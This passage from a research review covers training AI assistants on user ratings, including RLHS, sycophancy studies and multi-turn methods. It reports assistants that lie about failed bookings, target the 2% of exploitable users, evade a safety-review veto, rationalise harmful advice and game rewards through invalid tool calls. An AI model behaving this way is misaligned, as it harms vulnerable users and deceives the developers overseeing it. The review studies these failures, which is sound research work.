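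Timing matters differently in the two-turn settings. In the booking conversations, users gave their ratings before they could discover that they had no ticket. A rating collected at the airport would have been very different, so hindsight feedback could plausibly have prevented the lie. In the conversations about risky steps, users gave some of their ratings after experiencing an outcome, but this made matters worse because Williams and colleagues had programmed the step to feel good and the conversation ended before any harm could appear. They acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows that a later rating helps only if it comes late enough, or covers enough of the outcome, to include the harm.

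Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. This is weak evidence about the effect of longer horizons, because the method did not learn well enough from them.

### When only 2% of users can be exploited

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Exploitable users, whose background described them as gullible or overdependent, rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice.

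Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encouraged harmful behaviour in their conversations, while treating everyone else properly. It did this even when the backgrounds did not describe the exploitable users as gullible, so it could rely on other differences between the groups.

Training leads to this because matching the reply to the user earns the most approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are exploitable and give a thumbs-up only to harmful encouragement, while the other 980 give one only to sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 thumbs-up, giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 20, and matching the reply to the user earns all 1,000. Compared with giving everyone sound advice, matching raises the approval rate only from 98% to 100%, but every exploitable user receives harmful advice.

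An average over all users can easily hide such a change. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often detected little difference even in models trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A tester would need to examine conversations with the kind of user the model had learned to target to find the problem.

Paid raters offer some protection because a model normally knows nothing about the particular person who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. When users judge replies instead, their messages and stored memories can reveal a lot about them to the model.

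### Why the remedies only partly worked

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o mini, review the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a low threshold for removal. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

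In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided the bad rating and was less likely to trigger the veto. In the therapy and political settings, the reviewing model identified the harmful replies and removed many of them, but the assistant still learned from the remaining borderline conversations to give harmful replies.

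Asking the model to reason before it answered was not a safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model reason privately, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They had not rewarded this reasoning during training, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answers. But a developer who read it for signs of bad intent could easily be reassured.

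### How much can simulated users show?

One objection is that all of these ratings came from simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad replies. Williams and colleagues respond that at least a minority of real users might plausibly give such ratings, and that the 2% result shows a minority is enough for an assistant to learn to give bad replies. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people judging their answers. Testing on real users would have meant repeatedly releasing harmful models to them, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

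The reply is convincing that exploitable users need not be common, but less convincing that a model would learn the same behaviour from real ratings. Simulated users rate consistently and as often as the researchers like. Real users rate a tiny share of responses, sometimes by accident or for reasons unrelated to the advice, and OpenAI and other developers combine these ratings with other rewards. A small vulnerable group might then provide too little data for a model to learn to target it, or the learning might just take longer. The experiment shows that a model can learn such behaviour from ratings alone, but not how often this happens in real products.

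Williams and colleagues also did not compare early ratings with later ones from the same users. In the booking setting, that comparison would have shown directly whether users finding out they had no ticket was enough to stop the assistant from lying.

### Do real users reward harmful conversations?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues compared real users' thumbs ratings, as described earlier. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

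To find out how common such conversations are, they used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
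| A severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |

The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer than distorted beliefs but still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Actual harm is probably undercounted, since a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

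The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate for software development was below 1%, and software accounted for about 40% of all conversations. A developer who looks only at the overall rate will therefore underestimate the risk in personal conversations.

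When the assistant risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually validated what the person already thought rather than inventing facts. In the most severe cases, it told people that a conspiracy against them was real or that they had a divine mission, and the claims grew during the conversation. In other conversations, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives, or told them that someone they knew was a narcissist. Most users accepted these judgments and asked for more.

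The ratings don't prove that the harmful content caused the higher approval. Users rated whole conversations, and people seeking reassurance may rate more generously than people trying to fix code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each topic. The data also come from one company's assistant and from the small minority of users who leave ratings.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. This could reflect new models, a change in who gives ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in an assistant. The data cannot show whether training on ratings contributed.

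### Does the bias reach the reward model?

Thumbs ratings affect an assistant only if they influence its reward, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to disempower the user and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to choose the best reply from sets of different sizes.

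The proportion of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the sets grew, so the preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly opposed them. For comparison, the researchers made the same selections with an ideal judge that always picked a harmless reply if one was available, which the real preference model sometimes failed to do.

The preference model therefore lacked the strong bias that the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also gave little protection. That fits OpenAI's account of its incident, in which one reward had kept sycophancy down until other changes weakened its influence. A reward that is roughly neutral about a kind of reply cannot offset even a modest added reward for it. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two companies use different reward models and the 360 prompts were artificial. The model that classified the replies was also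 inconsistent, which could have hidden a real preference in either direction.

### Do people trust and return to a flattering assistant?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement itself increases users' approval, which observational ratings cannot show. The experiment randomly assigned people to an assistant that took their side or one that did not.

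The researchers first measured how often existing assistants take the user's side. Eleven models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

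Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a single reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The second, with 801, varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns.

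The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version, in points on rating scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, style varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
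| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. In the live chats, the approving assistant made people 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends, yet they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects were smaller than in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts.

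Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

When people believed that an AI had written the reply, they rated it lower and trusted it less than when they believed a person had, but it changed their opinion of the quarrel just as much. A warm tone made no significant difference to these opinions either. Participants often described the approving assistant as objective or fair, and approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A user who mistakes agreement for a neutral assessment may rate it highly because it seems accurate, not just because it is pleasant.

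These results seem to conflict with the studies in the previous section in which people did not prefer an extra-sycophantic assistant to an ordinary one. The results probably differ because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and the approving assistant in the live chats took users' sides about as often as leading commercial assistants did. Their experiment is therefore closer to a comparison between an ordinary assistant and a more critical one. They had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approving, so the experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from liking approval and how much from disliking criticism. Together, the studies suggest that adding more flattery may do little to make users like an assistant more, while making today's assistants more willing to disagree could make users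 like them less.

Participants in the live chats judged a whole conversation and still preferred the approving assistant, but they gave their ratings before they could act on the advice. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to apologise and to use the assistant again, not whether they did. They also didn't ask participants to rate the advice again once they knew how the relationship had turned out.

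## Does it help to judge advice only after its outcome is known?

A customer who asks an assistant to recommend a television judges the recommendation partly by how the assistant describes the set. If the assistant falsely says that a cheap set has the 8K picture she asked for, she will probably be pleased until she plugs it in. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes early ratings systematically misleading. A rater who has not seen the outcome must predict it, and the assistant's words can sway the prediction. Training then rewards replies that raise expectations, whether or not they lead to better results. Once the rater has seen the outcome, raising expectations no longer improves the rating.

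### Foresight and hindsight values

In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate these values:

foresight value = sum over possible states s of b(s | reply) × U(s, action)

hindsight value = sum over possible states s of P(s) × U(s, action)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K or not. The action is what the user does after reading the reply, and U is the action's value to the user in state s. The formulas differ only in their probabilities. The first uses b(s | reply), the probability the rater gives to s after reading the reply, while the second uses P(s), which comes from a source that has not read the reply.

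Suppose the listing doesn't give the resolution, and 20% of sets like this one have 8K. Buying the set is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, so its average value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant claims that the set has 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure of it and buys.

| What the assistant says | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
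|---|---|---|---|
| The set has 8K | Buys it | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| The listing doesn't give the resolution | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Switching from foresight to hindsight feedback changes which reply is favoured, from the false claim to the honest one. But the reply affects the hindsight value only through what the customer does, so hindsight feedback rewards good results rather than honesty itself. For example, a lie that led the customer to the best television in the shop would score as well as the truth.

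### Can a simulated outcome replace a real one?

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice is unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what happens after the user acts, and show the rater the result. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

The simulator must not base the outcome on what the assistant said. If it treated the claim about 8K as true, it would usually report that the customer got an 8K set, and the error in foresight feedback would return. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt prevents this. The simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but the assistant's wording can't make it more wrong.

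An independent simulator can still be inaccurate. If it estimated that 40% of such sets had 8K, buying one would appear to be worth −0.2, and the honest reply would still earn more reward. If it estimated 60%, buying would appear to be worth 0.2, and training would favour the false claim. An assistant can also earn reward by steering users towards whatever the simulator overrates. The method therefore works best where the simulator's errors are too small to change which reply earns more reward.

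### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing an online course. In each, a customer with one firm requirement chose one of three options or declined them all. Every option had a price and eight other features. Only the assistant could see the features, and some were marked as unspecified even for the assistant.

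The assistants were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations had given better service. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the conversations without seeing the outcome of its choice. With partial hindsight, it first received information about the option it had chosen. With oracle hindsight, it received full information.

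The researchers measured utility separately from satisfaction. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the requirement scored −1. An option that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, buying it scores 1, and buying another 8K set for $1,860 scores 0.77.

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama 2 in the shop. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike DPO, uses a separate reward model.

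| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, smaller simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 is far worse than buying nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71% of these simulated customers must have made one. Hindsight training produced a positive but modest result. It still worked when the assistant's own 7B model simulated the outcomes less accurately, which supports the claim that the simulator need not be perfect. With Llama 3, immediate feedback on restaurants and courses again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

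*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by some of the same researchers, tested the models trained on immediate feedback in 3,600 shopping scenarios that varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest item. Before this training, Llama 3 claimed that the item had the desired feature in 21% of cases when the assistant had no information about that feature, and in 12% of cases when the item lacked it. Afterwards, the rates were 85% and 68%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features suggested that it was not much more confused about the facts than before, but had mostly stopped reporting them.

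### A study with 200 shoppers

The training used only simulated customers, so Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained assistants with 200 human participants. They randomly assigned ten people to each assistant in each of ten shopping scenarios. Both assistants were versions of Llama 3 trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight.

Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose what to ask the assistant about from a short menu. The assistant's answers had been generated in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no further information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate measures how often buyers regretted the purchase.

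| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' first ratings differed by only 0.05 points, while individual ratings typically varied by about a point. A developer running an A/B test on those ratings would have concluded that the assistants were equally good. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the hindsight-trained assistant more than a point higher. Its first ratings also correlated significantly with utility, while the other assistant's did not. Early ratings can therefore be informative when the assistant describes the options accurately.

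These results are strong evidence that hindsight training improved the assistant in this shop. However, the purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so participants never experienced the consequences of a bad purchase. Participants tested the assistants but did not supply the training feedback. To check the simulated rater, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten further scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated rater every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a rater that matched the majority 90% of the time would still match it in all ten about 35% of the time.

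### Hindsight as information

Hindsight training changed measured sycophancy only slightly. After training Llama 3 only on shopping, Liang and colleagues separately tested how much its answers shifted when users expressed different preferences. The score (lower is better) was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight training, all reported without a margin of error. Average accuracy on tests of made-up information changed more, from 0.44 before training to 0.43 with immediate feedback and 0.50 with hindsight. That makes sense, since the assistant mainly learned whether false claims about products were rewarded and had little practice in disagreeing with a customer's opinions.

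The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of delay itself. Simulated outcomes arrive at once, and even the human participants gave both ratings within the same few minutes, with new information in between. The assistant already had a table of product features, and a rater with the same table could have spotted a false claim immediately. An immediate fact-check might therefore have worked as well as hindsight. Comparing the two is one of the ways proposed earlier to separate the effect of timing from that of information.

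For much personal advice, no such table exists, so a rater needs either a real outcome or a good forecast. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture events that unfold in several stages. Their shop is close to the easiest case, because it involves one purchase and a requirement that the item either meets or doesn't.

### The dishwasher the customer never heard about

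Even in the shop, partial hindsight could miss that a better option was available. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another cost $770. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one and said that nothing else qualified. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the outcome gave no reason to complain. The purchase scored 0.81 on the study's measure because a suitable machine was available for less.

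A customer who learns only how her own choice turned out can't tell whether another option would have been better. Similarly, someone might take a decent job on an assistant's advice and never learn that a better one was open. Oracle hindsight addresses this in a shop, where a researcher can reveal every option, but in real life nobody observes what would have happened if the assistant had given different advice.

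### Lucky outcomes and late harms

Luck can make poor advice look good. Suppose sound advice works out for 70% of people and poor advice for 50%, and a rater compares one outcome of each. When only one of the two succeeds, the poor advice is the one that succeeds 30% of the time. These errors add noise to training, but if there are enough cases and outcomes are fully reported, raters will still favor the sound advice more often.

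Rare disasters are more dangerous, because a comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much. Suppose cautious advice leaves everyone at 0, while risky advice gains 1 for 95% of people and loses 50 for the other 5%. The risky advice is worth −1.55 on average. Yet a rater shown one outcome of each prefers the risky advice 95% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula scores it 2.9 points higher. Hindsight comparisons can therefore teach an assistant to recommend such gambles. Scoring the size of each outcome or showing raters many simulated outcomes of the same advice would help.

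Hindsight must also come late enough to include any harm, as the risky-step experiment by Williams and colleagues showed. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the unseen future can matter. If the rater sees N steps after the advice, later events can change the difference in value between two replies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Without a hindsight discount, the largest possible difference is (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ), so the share that can remain unseen after N steps is γ^(N+1). If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, that share is 73% after 30 days and 2.5% after a year. A month of good results therefore guarantees little when harm can build up slowly.

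### What student evaluations miss

Universities have long collected ratings from students who don't yet know how useful a course will be. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared such ratings with students' later results at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy was unusually suitable because it assigned students to professors at random in its required courses, so good students could not seek out popular professors. Students who had learned little calculus also still had to take the courses that built on it.

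The data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West focused on introductory calculus, where every class had the same syllabus and exams. Professors shared the marking, each grading one question for all students, so a lenient professor could not raise the grades of their own class. The researchers estimated how much each professor raised students' results in calculus and, separately, in later mathematics, science and engineering courses.

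On all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, professors with higher ratings had students who did better in the current course and worse in later ones. For each extra point in a professor's average rating, the professor's estimated effect was 0.49 to 0.70 standard deviations higher on current results and 0.39 to 0.59 lower on later results, measured in standard deviations of the professors' effects. All six negative results were statistically weaker than the positive ones, and three were not significant at the 5% level.

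The professors' rankings showed a similar pattern. Their rank on one evaluation question had a correlation of 0.36 with their rank for students' results in the current course and −0.31 with their rank for students' results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations.

The effects on students were small. Moving from an average professor to one a standard deviation better changed a student's results by about 5% of a standard deviation, in either the current course or later ones. The pattern may not hold in every subject. Carrell and West's 2008 working paper, which covered more subjects, found that evaluations predicted current results in all of them but predicted later results poorly.

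Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. Less experienced professors, whose students did better in calculus and worse afterwards, may have taught more closely to the exam. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder in the next course to make up for it.

The exam results are as instructive for assistants as the ratings. Exams measure performance rather than opinion, yet the professors who raised exam scores the most tended to contribute less to later learning. A reward based on a real outcome can still be short-sighted if the outcome comes too early. The study does not show that later ratings would have been better, because nobody asked the students to rate their calculus professors again after the follow-on courses.

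### Training on what users do next

Some developers now train on what users do after receiving help, which is usually more informative than a thumbs-up. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the programming-tool company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model. The company can release a newly trained version every five hours. In a test with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement.

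A code edit that users keep is better evidence of usefulness than a compliment, although people also keep code with faults they haven't found. This feedback usually arrives within an hour, so it doesn't reflect problems that emerge months later.

The model also learned to keep bad outcomes from being counted. Cursor discarded cases from the training data if the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write could not lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they counted such cases. The first problem resembles the bias from users who don't report failures, except that the model caused the missing reports.

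*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared real outcomes with users' reactions more directly, although all the users were simulated. Small language models worked on tasks by day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge had access to the true outcome, while another, a separate language model, read only the user's request and reaction.

In a simulated shop where users knew whether they had got what they wanted, the scores of models trained on true outcomes rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. One model's score stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of a year. Most of the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase at all rather than from choosing better products.

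In one experiment, the judge that read users' reactions mistook warm thanks from customers who had given up for signs of success. Three of the five models trained on its judgments fell to 0–3 points after the first night. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, kept four of five models at 53–60 points for two weeks. But it accepted only about two lessons a day, and those four models had fallen to 9–22 points by day 60, even though few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp did not establish why.

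The stricter judge did much worse in a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the assistant had completed their request. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their flights, then thanked it and left, although it had failed to do so. The judge correctly classified such thanks as sincere, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. After 30 days, the success rate of the larger of the two models tested had fallen from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. When true outcomes were used instead, it rose from 28% to 35%.

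Even with true outcomes, success on all tasks fell from 23% to 13%. With reactions, it fell from 23% to 4%, but with only three runs of each, the difference between the final scores was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, and its performance on other kinds of tasks declined. Rewarding success can therefore narrow the range of tasks a model does well if most of its successes are of one kind.

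Kongsilp's experiment supports the main idea behind RLHS, but only for cases where users can find out what happened. The experiment involved completing tasks rather than giving advice, so it is not a replication. No independent team appears to have repeated the RLHS experiment.

Companies that recommend products and posts have dealt with slow outcomes for longer than developers of AI assistants. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising, reviews methods that predict long-term results from early signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one such method at Pinterest, a site for collecting images. The method rewards recommendations that lead people to save images and explore further, and treats a glance of less than a second as a bad sign. Developers can use such signals without waiting for the eventual result, as long as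 they keep checking the signals against it. But these companies often care most about whether people come back, and an assistant that encourages dependence could do well by that measure.

### Following up on real advice

Nobody appears to have trained a general assistant on what happened to people weeks after it gave them personal advice, but collecting those outcomes is feasible. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers reached about 95% of participants again two to three weeks later.

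At the follow-up, 76% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Immediately after the conversation it had been slightly worse, a difference that had disappeared by the follow-up. A reward based on mood at the end of the chat would have penalised personal advice for this temporary effect.

The trial also shows that outcomes can be misleading evidence of whether advice worked. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was also true in the control group, where the advice concerned hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to make changes, or more inclined to report that things have improved.

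Bad outcomes were just as hard to attribute. In every group, including the one that discussed hobbies, about 6–8% of participants got worse, as measured by short questionnaires on depression and anxiety. A training system that penalized the assistant whenever a user got worse would therefore penalize many harmless conversations. Comparing randomly assigned groups could separate the effect of the advice from everything else in people's lives, but a developer would have to follow about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of worsening from 7% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level.

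## Does rewarding whole conversations make an assistant less short-sighted?

Suppose someone asks an assistant who won last night's football final. Of the people who might ask this, 60% mean soccer and 40% mean American football. An assistant that assumes soccer gives the right answer to 60% of them. If it first asks which sport they mean, it can give everyone the right answer, but each person has to send another message. If a right answer scores 1 and the extra message lowers the score by 0.1, asking scores 0.9 and answering directly scores 0.6 on average. If 95% of people meant soccer, answering directly would score 0.95 and asking would be a mistake.

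When a chatbot needs more information, a rater who sees only its first reply can't easily judge whether a clarifying question would lead to a better answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters therefore tend to prefer a confident guess, and that this is why assistants rarely ask for clarification. A reward that covers the whole conversation can credit the question for the better answer that follows.

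### Ranking a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had often found different correct answers to the same question, depending on how they read it. A language model played one user for each answer. When the assistant asked a clarifying question, every simulated user replied, and the assistant then answered each one. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who received the answer they expected.

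They then trained copies of three models on the same pairs of clarifying questions, changing only the ranking within each pair. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies, and the other from the answers that the simulated users eventually received. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are high when a model finds the expected answers and gives few wrong ones.

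| Model | Before preference training | Questions ranked on reading | Questions ranked by the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by the later answer did better by 4 to 6 points. But it also used a list of correct answers that the reward model didn't have, so the gain may not come only from looking further ahead. The simulated users also knew the answers, whereas a real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't. Zhang and colleagues rejected any simulated reply that contained the answer, but subtler hints could have remained. Hints might partly explain why asking first also helped with questions that had only one meaning, raising Llama 2's score from 25 to 38.

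Learning when to ask was harder. One version of Llama 2 could either answer or ask a clarifying question, and it asked 56% of the time. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, hardly better than the 52.1% expected if it had asked equally often but at random. It was somewhat better at answering directly when its answer would be right.

### Comparing two finished conversations

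Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, developed an early formal method for longer conversations, called multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO). The model holds two complete conversations from the same starting point, and a judge decides which is better. Nobody rates the individual replies. The method instead values each reply by what tends to follow it:

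value of a reply = average probability that the judge prefers the finished conversation − α × drift in this reply and later ones

Drift is the KL divergence from the starting model, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Each conversation is compared with one that the current model held from the beginning, so a reply has a high value if it tends to produce conversations that beat the model's usual ones. Training makes such replies more likely, then repeats the process using the improved model's conversations for comparison. Shani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, this leads to a model that no other model beats more than half the time, once the penalty is included. Unlike the Bradley–Terry formula, the proof does not require conversations to have scores, so it holds even if judges prefer conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A.

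For their main test, the researchers had Google's Gemini Ultra write conversations between a teacher and a student. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion, but the teacher did not know the preference at first. The researchers trained small models to play both parts, then used different methods to improve the teacher. In the standard single-turn method, an AI judge compared two possible replies and estimated which would have the better effect on the rest of the conversation. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations to the second's. The MTPO figures are for its best-performing variant.

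| Comparison | Model with 770 million parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

One pairing has a range because its published figures disagree slightly. The first row is the fairest test of conversation-level rewards because both methods turn preferences into scores. MTPO's larger lead over single-turn RLHF is partly due to the different way it uses preferences.

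In a second single-turn method, the judge saw how the conversation continued after each reply before choosing between the replies. When a smaller judge compared the resulting teachers, this method did no better than the first, winning 48.5% of the time, and multi-turn RLHF beat it 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that the judgements go out of date because the continuations come from the original model, and training changes how the model continues a conversation. In this experiment, showing the judge later turns was therefore not enough unless the teacher also kept practising whole conversations as it changed.

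All of these preferences came from Gemini Ultra rather than from people. Its instructions included looking for qualities such as clarity, enthusiasm and a student who felt comfortable asking questions, as well as whether the student had understood the topic. The reward covered a whole lesson but still measured how the lesson seemed, much like the student evaluations that Carrell and West studied. Multi-turn training produced lessons that this judge preferred, but the results don't show whether a student would have learned more from them.

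### Two continuations from the same point

MTPO trains a second network to estimate the value of each reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe a simpler method called REFUEL. The model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two different replies at that point, and continues the conversation to the end from each. A reward model then scores both conversations. Everything before the two replies was identical, so the difference in scores is an estimate of the difference in their long-run value. It is a noisy estimate, since either conversation might have gone well or badly by chance, but the errors average out over many pairs. Training adjusts the model to bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

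(1/η) × [ln(new / old probability of reply A) − ln(new / old probability of reply B)] = score of A's conversation − score of B's conversation

The number η (eta) controls how much the model changes in each round. Suppose A's conversation scores 0.2 higher than B's and η is 5. The update should then multiply the odds of A over B by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7. If the two replies were equally likely before, A now has a 73% chance and B has 27%.

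REFUEL addresses a second weakness of ordinary training. Developers often train a model on only the last reply in a recorded conversation, treating everything before it as a long prompt. The model then practises continuing conversations that another model began, but in use it has to continue conversations that contain its own earlier replies and mistakes.

Gao and colleagues tested both changes on Llama 3 8B, using Llama 3.1 70B to simulate the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with the original model's. The table shows the average win rate over the five turns for REFUEL (bottom right cell) and for three versions of the single-turn method it builds on.

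| What training improves | Practice on recorded conversations | Practice on the model's own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Any reply, judged by how the conversation ends | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change added about 2.5 points. When models practised on their own conversations, looking ahead made no difference to the first reply, and both versions won 55.2% of comparisons. At the third turn, however, REFUEL won 58.8% and the version that improved only the last reply won 54.2%. These differences are small, and with 500 test conversations, chance alone could shift the win rate at a single turn by about 4 points either way.

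REFUEL also did better than the last-reply version when the researchers fixed all the user's messages in advance, winning 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, compared with 73.4%. No reply could draw more information out of the user in that test, so at least part of the benefit must come from something other than asking good questions, perhaps from keeping later replies consistent with earlier ones.

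### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM, from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, simulates the future separately for each reply. It works in four steps:

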